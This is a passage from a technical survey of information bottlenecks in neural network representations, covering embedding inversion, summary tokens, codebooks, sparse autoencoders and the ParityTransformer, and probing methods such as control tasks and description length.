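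Crammed vectors are very hard to interpret. Kuratov and colleagues searched several times for a vector that encodes the same 64-token text, each time from a different random starting point. The solutions were hardly more alike than vectors for different texts, and vectors on the straight line between two solutions produced errors. *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on code completion, reports that small changes to a crammed vector often turned the output into completely different text. It also describes an attempt to train a network to predict crammed vectors from an ordinary encoding of the text, but the network could only memorize a small set of them. These results make it unlikely that the space has a direction for tense or topic.

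The model can't make much use of such a vector either. Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of the full text it encoded and gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how the text continues. Although the model could still read the original text, its accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions for which the model had to write out its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking attention to the encoded vector in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal but ruined the reconstruction. Tarasov and colleagues interpret this as brittle steering, in which the vector pushes the model to recite a text without giving it content it can use for anything else.

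That conclusion applies to vectors that were each optimized only to reconstruct a single text. An encoder has to produce vectors for texts it has never seen, so it can't use a separate code for each text. Its vectors are therefore probably more orderly.

### Reading text back out of embeddings

Search engines use encoders that give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, called text embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that the embedding of a short text retains much of the exact wording, although the encoders are not trained for reconstruction and many users had assumed the wording was lost. Morris and colleagues trained one network to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. After each correction, they ran the new guess through the original encoder and used the difference between its embedding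 and the target to guide the next correction.

The encoder GTR-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, the width used in the arithmetic above. For 32-token Wikipedia passages, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and following several candidates in parallel raised this to 92%. Thirty-two tokens contain at most about 480 bits, or 4% of the vector's nominal capacity. With an OpenAI encoder, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts averaging 81 tokens. Morris and colleagues also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes, so an inexact reconstruction may still contain the sensitive information.

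The jump from 40.6% to 92% came from a better search over the same vectors. Recovery rates depend on the recovery method as well as the representation, so a low rate does not prove that the information is missing. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial encoders with only five rounds of correction and no parallel candidates. On health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters, they recovered 47.4% from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's encoder and 14.8% from GTR-base, ignoring capitalization. The vectors have 1,536, 1,024 and 768 numbers respectively, so recovery rose with width, but the encoders differ in many other ways and width may not be the reason. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and warn against treating the figures as a ranking.

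An embedding is hardly a bottleneck for a sentence or two, since the vector holds enough information to reconstruct the wording. But extracting that wording took two networks with about 235 million parameters each, millions of training examples and repeated access to the encoder. The wording therefore doesn't count as "recoverable", which requires that a simple reader be able to extract it.

### Summary tokens

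A language model attends to every token of its prompt each time it writes a new token, so long prompts take a lot of computation. Summary tokens are extra positions that take the prompt's place. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) insert a few "gist" tokens after an instruction and change the attention mask, which determines what each position can attend to. Later tokens can attend to the gist tokens but not the instruction, so ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to store the information it needs from the instruction in the gist positions. This method compressed prompts by up to 26 times with little loss in answer quality.

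The mask stops later tokens from attending directly to the instruction, but it puts only a very loose nominal limit on how much information can reach them through the gist tokens. Later tokens attend to each gist token in every layer, so the model has to store that token's key and value, the two vectors that attention uses to read a position, for every layer. In LLaMA-7B, one of the models used, this is 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 16-bit numbers, or about 4.2 million bits per gist token.

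The in-context autoencoder of Ge and colleagues is closer to the running example of an encoder and a decoder with one vector between them. The decoder is a frozen language model, and the encoder is the same model with a small trainable add-on. The encoder turns a text into a short row of vectors, which replace the text in the decoder's input. Training starts with reproducing and continuing the text, then moves on to practical tasks. According to Kuratov and colleagues, the method compresses effectively by a factor of four. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, it has room for 65,536 bits and replaces about four tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could recite more than a thousand tokens from a vector of that size, so the autoencoder is almost certainly limited by the encoder's ability to find a good vector rather than by the vector's size. Another compressor reached a factor of 480, but with a substantial loss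 of quality.

*Multi-Vector Index Compression in Any Modality* (2026) describes the simplest form of summary tokens, for use in document search. The encoder reads a document with m memory tokens appended, each of which can attend to the whole document. The system then discards all other positions, so the memory tokens' representations are the only summary of the document that it keeps.

Little is known about what summary tokens contain, but *Say More with Less* (2024) offers some direct evidence. Its method trains an encoder to compress a prompt into gist vectors, then uses the decoder of an unmodified language model to write those vectors out in words. Using the resulting short texts as prompts made Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer more accurately, so some of the content can be put into words that a different model can use. However, a fluent text that is useful as a prompt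 could still omit or misrepresent most of what the vectors hold.

### Choosing from a list of codes

Vector quantization replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a list of vectors called a codebook, and the decoder receives only that entry. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The outputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, −0.1) both become (1, 0), so no decoder can tell them apart.

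With 1,024 entries, the rate is at most 10 bits, however wide the entries are. The rate is lower if the encoder uses some entries more than others. If half of all inputs get the same entry and the rest are spread evenly over the other 1,023, the rate is about 6 bits. An encoder can raise the limit by producing several codes per input, and 64 codes from this list can carry up to 640 bits.

A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the gradient is zero. The usual workaround is to pass the decoder's gradient back to the encoder as if the output had not been replaced by that entry. Training also moves each entry towards the outputs it replaces. An entry far from every output may never move, and codebooks often end up with many unused entries.

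A person can check each of 1,024 codes, but not every possible value of a vector of real numbers. However, the inputs assigned the same code may not share a property that anyone could describe. When an input gets several codes, the meaning of one may depend on the others, as when a verb's tense can be read only from two bits together.

In 2023, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman applied codebooks to the inside of language models, as Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their "codebook features" replace the activation at each layer with the sum of a few entries from a large codebook. If the model may pick 8 of 1,024 entries and adds them with equal weight, there are about 2⁶⁵ possible sums, so each position can pass on about 65 bits at that layer. In models of up to 410 million parameters, Tamkin and colleagues reported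 features that people could interpret, and steered the output by switching codes on. Mack and colleagues point out that using a wide codebook at every layer of a larger model requires very large computing resources.

### Sparse codes fitted after training

Language models appear to represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions. They can do this by giving features directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the vector points in that feature's direction, so it is clear which one it is. When all three are equally active, they cancel out and the vector is zero, the same as when none are active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

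A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It takes an activation x from a finished model, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, keeps only the K largest, and rebuilds the activation from those:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Some versions replace the fixed K with a penalty on the total strength of the features. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. A person or another language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

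Mack and colleagues fitted autoencoders with 32,768 features, 48 of them active at a time, to activations of 1,024 numbers. Specifying which 48 are active takes about 517 bits, and their strengths take another 768 at 16 bits each. The sparse description can therefore hold about 1,300 bits, compared with 16,384 for the activation itself at the same precision.

But the limit applies only to the description, because the model never uses x̂. It goes on computing with x, including whatever the features failed to capture. An autoencoder can therefore produce tidy features that have little to do with the model's own computation. Mack and colleagues cite two studies that warn of this. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights got automatic naming scores close to those of autoencoders fitted to trained transformers. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues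 found that autoencoders with partly random features did as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

### A sparse layer inside the model

If the sparse code sits inside the model and is the only input to the next computation, that computation can depend only on features in the code. The obstacle is the dictionary's size. For a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, a dictionary of 32,768 directions takes 67 million parameters per layer, or 1.6 billion over 24 layers, compared with 1.3 billion in the whole ordinary model.

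Mack and colleagues get round this in the ParityTransformer by calculating the directions instead of learning and storing them. Each feature has a number i, written in binary. Each of the d coordinates of its direction has the same size, and its sign depends on a fixed selection of the binary digits of i:

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big((-1)^{p_1(i)}, \ldots, (-1)^{p_d(i)}\big),$$

where $p_k(i)$ is 1 if the digits selected for coordinate k contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. This is the parity in the name.

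In a small example with four coordinates and three binary digits, the coordinates select the digits {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Feature 101 has parities 1, 1, 1, 0, which give the direction ½(−1, −1, −1, +1). Feature 100 has parities 1, 1, 0, 1, which give the direction ½(−1, −1, +1, −1). The dot product of the two directions is zero, so they are perpendicular.

For the real model, Mack and colleagues take the selections from an error-correcting code. They prove that no two directions have an inner product above about 0.06 with 1,024 coordinates, or about 0.04 with 2,048. An inner product of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they are identical. The table of selections for 2,048 coordinates takes up less than 6 kilobytes and could generate over four million directions.

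At each layer, the model selects active features without scoring all of them. The first d features are the vector's coordinates, so their scores can be read directly from it. The model keeps the 16 with the largest scores. It then scores only the "children" of those 16, which are features whose binary numbers differ from the parent's by one of a fixed set of patterns, and keeps the 32 with the highest scores. A version with a third level also scores the children of those 32. Each score is measured relative to that feature's running average and spread. Without this adjustment, up to 90% of the features became permanently inactive in early experiments.

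The weighted sum of the selected directions, rescaled to the length of the original vector, goes into the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network that processes each position separately. By the same count as for the autoencoder, this sum can carry roughly 1,250 bits. Attention still receives the full, dense vectors, and the residual stream carries them to the next layer, so the model as a whole has no bottleneck. Mack and colleagues also tried the sparse layer before attention, which gave similar losses but features that were harder to interpret.

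Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters, about the scale of GPT-2, on 20 billion tokens each. An ordinary model reached about the same loss with 3 billion tokens at the larger size and 2.1 billion at the smaller. Each token also took 1.2 times as long to process in the larger ParityTransformer and 1.5 times as long in the smaller, so training took about 8 times as much compute at the larger size and 14 times as much at the smaller. Mack and colleagues compare this with another route to interpretability, training models whose weights are mostly zero, which others have estimated takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training. They say the sparse layer puts no obvious ceiling on capability, and benchmark scores were similar at equal loss, though the ordinary model would have been clearly better with equal data.

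The evidence on legibility is mixed and depends on what legibility means. The ParityTransformer did slightly better than autoencoders fitted to ordinary models when a simple probe had to recover facts from a few features. It also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate whenever a more specific one is active. It did worse on automatic naming than both kinds of autoencoder in the comparison. A feature can have a positive or a negative score, and the two signs usually corresponded to unrelated concepts, so the researchers counted them as separate features.

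Mack and colleagues took pairs of prompts, such as a sentence about a nurse and one about a mechanic, and changed the active features one by one until the model completed one prompt as if it had read the other. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on all three tasks. The counting method favoured it somewhat, because swapping one active feature for another counted as one edit in the ParityTransformer but two in an autoencoder, where each edit changed the strength of a single feature. One of the tasks also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs.

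To test steering, the researchers strengthened features for a concept such as "war" and had a language model score how far the text moved towards that concept, from 0 to 2. The best average score was 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the autoencoders. Both scores are low, but the ParityTransformer's text stayed fluent under stronger steering than the autoencoders' text did.

### Noise on the attention pathways

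Noise limits how much a real number can carry. If a signal has variance S and the noise has variance N, and both are Gaussian, one number carries

$$\tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits. With equal variances that is half a bit. A network can defeat fixed noise by making its signals larger, however, and at ten times the amplitude the same number carries 3.3 bits. Noise therefore limits little without some restraint on the signal, and here an explicit penalty comes back in.

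*From independent patches to coordinated attention* uses the KL penalty of the variational bottleneck, which penalizes both large signals and low noise. The model is a small vision transformer that cuts an image into 196 patches, keeps one vector for each, and classifies the image from the average of these vectors. It has 12 layers with three attention heads each, and a head is a unit that collects information from other patches. Each head computes its message to a patch in the usual way. A small encoder then turns the message into a noisy code, and a small decoder turns the code back into a message, which the model adds to the patch's vector. Together, the 36 channels carry all the information that passes between patches. The model does not restrict what a patch's own vector holds.

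With attention removed, so that patches could not communicate, the model still classified 69.2% of images correctly on a set with 100 classes, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified model. About one nat of communication for every ten patches, or 28 bits for a whole image, added one or two percentage points, and ten times as much added about two more. Without communication, the top choices of the patches in one image were often as varied as an even spread over more than 50 classes, but this variety shrank steadily as the penalty fell.

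When the penalty weight λ was 10, only one of the 36 heads sent anything measurable, and its message was effectively a single positive or negative number. The patches with the strongest messages suggested that a negative number marked a patch as part of a repeated pattern. The researcher tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image. Across 1,024 images, more copies moved the number further in the negative direction. Two more models trained from different random starts each developed a head that appeared to do the same. This is unusually good evidence because the researcher used the interpretation to predict how the message would respond to a change in the image, and the prediction was correct.

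The messages became harder to read as λ decreased. At λ = 4, four heads were active, and at least one of them clearly did not respond to repetition. At λ = 1, 14 heads were active, few of which closely matched any of the four, and at λ = 0.01 all 36 were active. The messages were easy to read only where accuracy was still near that of a model without attention.

### Which limit binds

A limit binds if loosening it would change what information gets through. By this test, the binding limit is often only weakly related to the nominal capacity.

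| Restriction | Nominal capacity | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| One crammed vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 bits | The frozen decoder, at under 5,000 bits |
| A text embedding of 768 numbers | 12,288 bits | The encoder's training and the reader's skill |
| One gist token, LLaMA-7B | About 4.2 million bits | Probably how well the model learns to compress |
| One of 1,024 codes | 10 bits | The number of codes |
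| 48 active features, small ParityTransformer | About 1,250 bits per position and layer | Sparsity, but only for the MLP |
| Noisy attention messages | None fixed in advance | The noise together with the penalty |

A vector's width would limit the encoder if the vector were very short, say four or five numbers, or if the numbers had very low precision. At commonly used widths, encoders that perform poorly usually do so for other reasons.

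The decoder affects legibility in a way that the number of bits doesn't capture. A strong decoder can unpack a scrambled code, so training doesn't penalize scrambling. A weak decoder doesn't limit I(X;Z), but information it can't extract does nothing to lower the loss. The encoder therefore has to represent useful facts in a form simple enough for that decoder, and other simple decoders may be able to extract them too. Some methods for training text encoders deliberately weaken the decoder so that it has to rely on the vector.

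## Probing: testing what a representation contains

Much of what researchers know about the contents of summary vectors comes from probes, or from edits along directions that probes and similar methods find. But a probe's score is easy to over-interpret, and most of the methods below are meant to correct for that.

### A linear probe step by step

Suppose the fact is whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs a few thousand labelled sentences through it and saves one vector z for each. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

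$$p(\text{past}\mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}.$$

With z = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the sum is 2.0 and the probability is 88%. Training adjusts only w and b on some of the sentences, and the probe is scored on the rest. When Fedzechkina and colleagues probed vision-language models, they made several noisy versions of each picture and kept all versions of a picture together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognizing pictures from its training data.

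A probe's score needs a baseline. Guessing the most common label is the easiest baseline to beat, and an encoder with random weights is much harder. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech. The probe was 97.8% accurate on the first trained layer, 95.7% when every layer above the word vectors had random weights, and 91.3% on the word vectors alone. Training the upper layers therefore added about two percentage points.

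A high score shows that the fact can be recovered from the representation, not that the model uses it. The probe is separate from the model, so it would score just as well if every later layer ignored the direction w. A low score is also limited evidence that the fact is absent, since a linear probe cannot recover a fact stored as the XOR of two bits.

### Random labels as a control

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. *walk* is usually a verb, so a probe that recognizes the word can memorize the label "verb" without the vector containing anything about grammar, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that *walk* might be an adjective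 wherever it occurred and *the* might be a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
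| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorize almost anything. Shrinking it helped a lot, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate on real tags than one on the second layer, but the second-layer probe was more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

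If that explanation is right and some vectors make words easier to identify, the method has a weakness, because the score on random labels depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. Selectivity is still a common check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents it as a baseline for probes. But it is best treated as a warning about memorization, not as a measure of how much grammar a vector holds.

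### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov put accuracy and effort on one scale by treating the probe as a way of sending labels. A sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a trained probe for the first block, so each label costs log₂K bits if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

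$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

If 16 sentences are each in the past or present tense, encoding the first four tense labels takes 4 bits, one per label. If a probe trained on those four gives the correct tense a probability of 0.8 on each of the next four, their labels need 1.3 bits. If the probe trained on all eight gives it 0.95, the last eight need 0.6 bits, for a total of 5.9 instead of 16. With a representation that makes tense harder to extract, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.6, and the total would be 13.9 bits. With thousands of training examples, probes on the two representations might be equally accurate.

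On ELMo's word vectors, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real grammatical ones (93.7%), so accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly. Description length, where lower is better, ranked them correctly, at 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. A second version of the method, which counts the probe's weights directly in the description length, gave the same ranking. It also pruned the probe during training, leaving hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none. Because description length grows with the number of labels, it can be compared only within the same dataset.

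### Why computation can make information usable

Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, is the information that a fixed set of readers 𝒱 can extract from a representation, and a probe estimates it directly. If the two tenses are equally common, a reader without the vector has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe has an average surprise of 0.3 bits on new sentences, the linearly usable information is about 0.7 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple set of readers, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Mutual information is much harder to estimate for long vectors. One popular estimator can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its batch size, so with batches of 1,024 examples its estimate is at most 10 bits, however much information there is.

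The definition also explains how processing X can increase the information a reader can extract. Suppose a function g is applied to X before a reader f sees it. Mutual information is defined over all possible readers, including the one that applies g and then f, so applying g in advance can't increase it and may reduce it. A restricted set 𝒱 may not contain that combined reader. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes and g is nonlinear, for example, a linear probe on g(X) can compute functions of X that no linear probe on X can.

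A bottleneck could improve readability while discarding content. In the earlier example, where a random bit k hides the tense t, an encoder that computes t and sends only that bit cuts the rate from 2 bits to 1 and makes tense readable by a linear probe. Tense becomes readable because the encoder computes t, and it would be just as readable if the encoder also sent k. Discarding k helps only indirectly, if the limited capacity pushes training towards computing t instead of copying the raw bits.

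A tight limit on the rate doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read what a representation contains. Suppose an encoder has exactly two bits to send tense and number. There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations to the four codes, and all of them carry 2 bits, so the limit doesn't favor any of them. In 8 of them, a linear probe can read both facts. In the other 16, it reads one fact perfectly and gets nothing about the other.

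### Probes shaped like part of the model

The definition does not specify which readers to allow. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that the choice should depend on the model. A probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract from its input should have exactly that component's architecture. Under this principle, a linear probe is right for a final linear layer, but not necessarily for earlier components.

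They applied the principle to attention heads and syntax. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, with one word attached to a root. Their probe is a single attention head with freshly initialized weights, trained so that its attention picks out these links. If $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight on a link between i and j, the probability of a tree is

$$q(\text{tree}) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all trees}}\prod_{(i,j)} w_{ij}}.$$

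The sentence *dogs bark* has two possible trees, since either word can attach to the root. Suppose the head gives 0.8 to *dogs* attaching to *bark* and 0.7 to *bark* attaching to the root. For the other tree, it gives 0.2 to *dogs* attaching to the root and 0.3 to *bark* attaching to *dogs*. The products are 0.56 and 0.06, so the correct tree has a probability of 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. Its surprise is about 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess.

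An English sentence in the data contains about 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT's seventh layer, and much less from an untrained model. A more restricted probe, of a type common in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits, so that work probably underestimated how much attention could extract.

Pimentel and colleagues then put the attention weights computed by BERT's own heads into the same formula. None of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. A head of that form could have extracted the syntactic information, but no single head visibly did. Several heads might still extract it together, so the result doesn't rule out that BERT uses syntax, and the researchers leave the question open.

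The decoder is the component that matters for a summary vector. A probe copied from a large transformer decoder would be very powerful and would show what the decoder could extract from the vector, but not whether a person with simple tools could read it. A bottleneck might well make the vector more useful to the decoder without making it easier for a person to read, or vice versa.

### Removing or editing a property

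A test of use has to change the representation and watch the output. If a probe has found a direction w for tense, scaled to length 1, the simplest edit removes that component:

$$z' = z - (w\cdot z)\,w.$$

For z = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), this gives (0.8, −0.6). The probe's sum is now zero for this and every other sentence, so the probe does no better than chance. Subtracting the component twice gives (−0.4, −2.2) and changes the probe's output from 88% past to 88% present. The rest of the model then runs on the edited vector. If it uses w for tense, the second edit should change the tense of the output and nothing else.

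Either result may have another explanation. The output may change because almost any edit of that size disrupts the model, so researchers should also test edits of the same size in random directions. The output may stay the same because tense is still present in another form, which a new probe trained on the edited vectors can reveal. In an ordinary transformer, later layers may also get the information from other positions. A single summary vector removes this last problem because the decoder has no other source, even if the vector is no easier to read.

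Patching, another causal check, copies a representation from one run of a model into another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines it with probing. The probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. A control that gave each word a random label would have missed this shortcut. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

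### What sentence vectors contain

Conneau and colleagues popularized probing single sentence vectors in 2018. They built tasks that range from surface properties, such as sentence length, through syntax, to the tense of the main verb and whether its subject and object are singular or plural. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, ran these tasks on BERT with logistic regression as the probe. They scored each result relative to the best model in their comparison, which was set to 100, and averaged the scores over BERT's layers.

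| Sentence vector | Surface | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] vector | 45.6 | 78.2 | 90.3 |
| Average over all positions | 78.9 | 86.0 | 93.7 |

The [CLS] vector is worse on everything, and far worse on surface properties. That makes sense, because BERT's training never required [CLS] to hold the whole sentence. Replacing the logistic regression with a small network did not significantly change the scores, so most of what these probes could find was linearly readable.

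SONAR, a translation model from Meta, has a bottleneck between its encoder and decoder. The encoder pools a text into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder writes the text back in whatever language a separate token specifies. In an informal experiment, users of the model encoded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. A sentence and its translation always had closer vectors than two unrelated sentences did. The small difference between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector pointed in almost the same direction each time, so the source language was easy to recover. But shifting an English vector along that direction, into the Spanish region, did not change the decoded text. The experiment was small and covered only two languages, but on these sentences the decoder did not use the source language even though it was recoverable from the vector.

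Edits to individual words did change the output. The experimenters encoded a row of filler tokens with *cat* in fourth place, subtracted the vector for the same row with *dog*, and added the difference to the vector for "dog a bit dog b". The decoder replaced both *dog*s with *cat*. When both filler rows also had *dog* in first place, the difference changed only the fourth word. An attempt to replace the verb *bit* with *apple* produced *likes* instead. The decoder strongly tends to write grammatical text, so the output of an edit reflects that tendency as well as the contents of the vector. Position was represented less consistently than words. As a word moved along a row of fillers, the row's vector traced a smooth arc through the space. A step along that arc also moved other words, but the arc changed completely with a different filler.

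Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for directions without choosing a property beforehand. One project trained them on 31 million sentence vectors from a small text autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder for vectors of 1,024 numbers had about 8,000 features. GPT-4 named each feature from the 50 sentences that activated it most, then estimated what share of the activating sentences and what share of the non-activating ones fit the name. The confidence score was the difference between the two shares, so names that fit everything, such as "coherent English sentences", scored low. The highest-scoring features included French text, baking, and sentences beginning with a particular letter.

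Because the model had a decoder, the project could also test whether the decoder used these features. Raising the French feature turned an English passage into broken French, and raising a feature for questions turned a statement into a question. Raising a nautical feature added ships and sailors but also changed much of the other text. A slower method, which adjusted the vector until the other features returned to their original strengths, preserved more of the wording. The examples were hand-picked and the features were named from their strongest activations, so the results show that some features can be named and are used, but not how many. The unintended changes suggest that few features are fully separated from the others.

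### What survives each narrowing

Fedzechkina and colleagues followed the same information through successively narrower representations. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, plus ordinary photographs. They probed four kinds of representation at the moment the model answered a question, such as whether the image contained a grey rubber cube.

The residual stream is the widest. The next is a trajectory from a tuned lens, a small learned transformation that estimates, at every layer, what the final scores would be if the model stopped there. The trajectory keeps only the estimates for the two leading answers, so it has two numbers per layer. The researchers compared it with an equal number of the model's actual final scores for different tokens, between 66 and 82 depending on the model. The narrowest representation is the final scores for "yes" and "no"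 alone. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Probe reads | Noise level (error) | Colour of the object | Number of other objects (error) | Person in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer of the residual stream | 0.01 | 85% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Trajectory of two scores | 0.03 | 62% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Equal number of final scores | 0.05 | 85% | 1.27 | 73% |
| Two final scores | 0.78 | 14% | 1.78 | 50% |
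| Guessing | 1.00 | 12% | 2.00 | 50% |

The object's colour was still fully recoverable from a few dozen final scores, while the count of other objects became less recoverable at each step. No question in the photograph test asked about people, yet a probe could often detect whether a person was present. The question often named the object's colour, so part of the 85% may come from the question rather than the image. When the researchers separated the attributes the question mentioned from those it didn't, accuracy on the unmentioned ones was somewhat lower but still well above chance.

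With only two scores left, nearly all the information is lost. The error on noise level fell only from 1.00 to 0.78, and the probe identified the type of noise correctly 37% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. These results are weaker than the paper suggests when it describes image noise as highly predictable even at this stage. The other two models did better on noise type, at about 50%.

Many commercial services reveal only the 20 highest scores for each answer. When the researchers simulated this limit, colour accuracy dropped to at most 48%, still four times chance. Such a probe needed 100 queries to beat chance, and its accuracy levelled off at around 5,000. These results raise a privacy concern, since a user's image may leak through an answer to an unrelated question.

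The experiment is more limited as evidence about legibility. The final scores are a by-product of choosing a word, and the model was not trained to work from a restricted set of them. The experiment also included no causal edits.

### What a fair test needs

None of these experiments compares a model with a bottleneck to an otherwise identical model without one. In the running example, a fair comparison would train two systems on the same passages, for the same number of steps and with encoders of the same size. The decoder would receive only the summary vector in one system, but could also attend to the encoder's output at every position in the other. Matching the training data matters because representations change as training continues. The comparison of the ParityTransformer with ordinary models matched them on loss instead.

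The comparison must also use the same probe and the same labelled examples. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that a linear probe's excess error splits into one part due to the representation and another due to the limited number of labels. A yes/no probe has 65 parameters to fit on a vector of 64 numbers, and 2,049 on a vector of 2,048. With few labels, the shorter vector may score higher merely because its probe is easier to train. Using vectors of equal width avoids this problem, and a description length or a learning curve shows how much the number of labels matters. The researcher must also decide which vector to read from the system without a bottleneck. For BERT, the choice between [CLS] and an average changed the surface score by 33 points, so a careless choice could decide the result.

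The test needs a strong probe as well as the linear one, to separate how much information the vector holds from how easily it can be read. Suppose the bottleneck lowers the strong probe's estimate for tense from 0.95 to 0.90 bits but raises the linear probe's from 0.4 to 0.8. Tense has become easier to read, even though the vector holds slightly less information about it. If both estimates rise, the vector may just hold more information about tense. The researcher should choose the properties to test in advance and include some that the training task doesn't need, because a bottleneck that makes tense easier to read might erase the names of the people in the passage. The comparison should include random-label controls, untrained encoders and several training runs, both with and without the bottleneck.

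Finally, the researcher runs a causal check by reversing tense in each system, letting the decoder write, and recording how often the tense changes and how much of the other wording stays the same. These results are compared with those of random edits of the same size. In the system without a bottleneck, the researcher has to edit every position the decoder can read, because editing only one vector would leave tense intact in the others and make the bottleneck look better than it is.

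## Masked autoencoding of text through a single vector

BERT was trained mostly to predict hidden tokens. Training hides about 15% of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts each one from its output at that position. Attention gives that position access to every visible token, so the model never has to gather information about the whole text in one vector. The final [CLS] vector isn't used to predict the hidden tokens, so it doesn't affect this loss. Lu, He and colleagues (2021) note in *Less is More* that nothing therefore guarantees that this vector holds enough information for tasks about the whole text.

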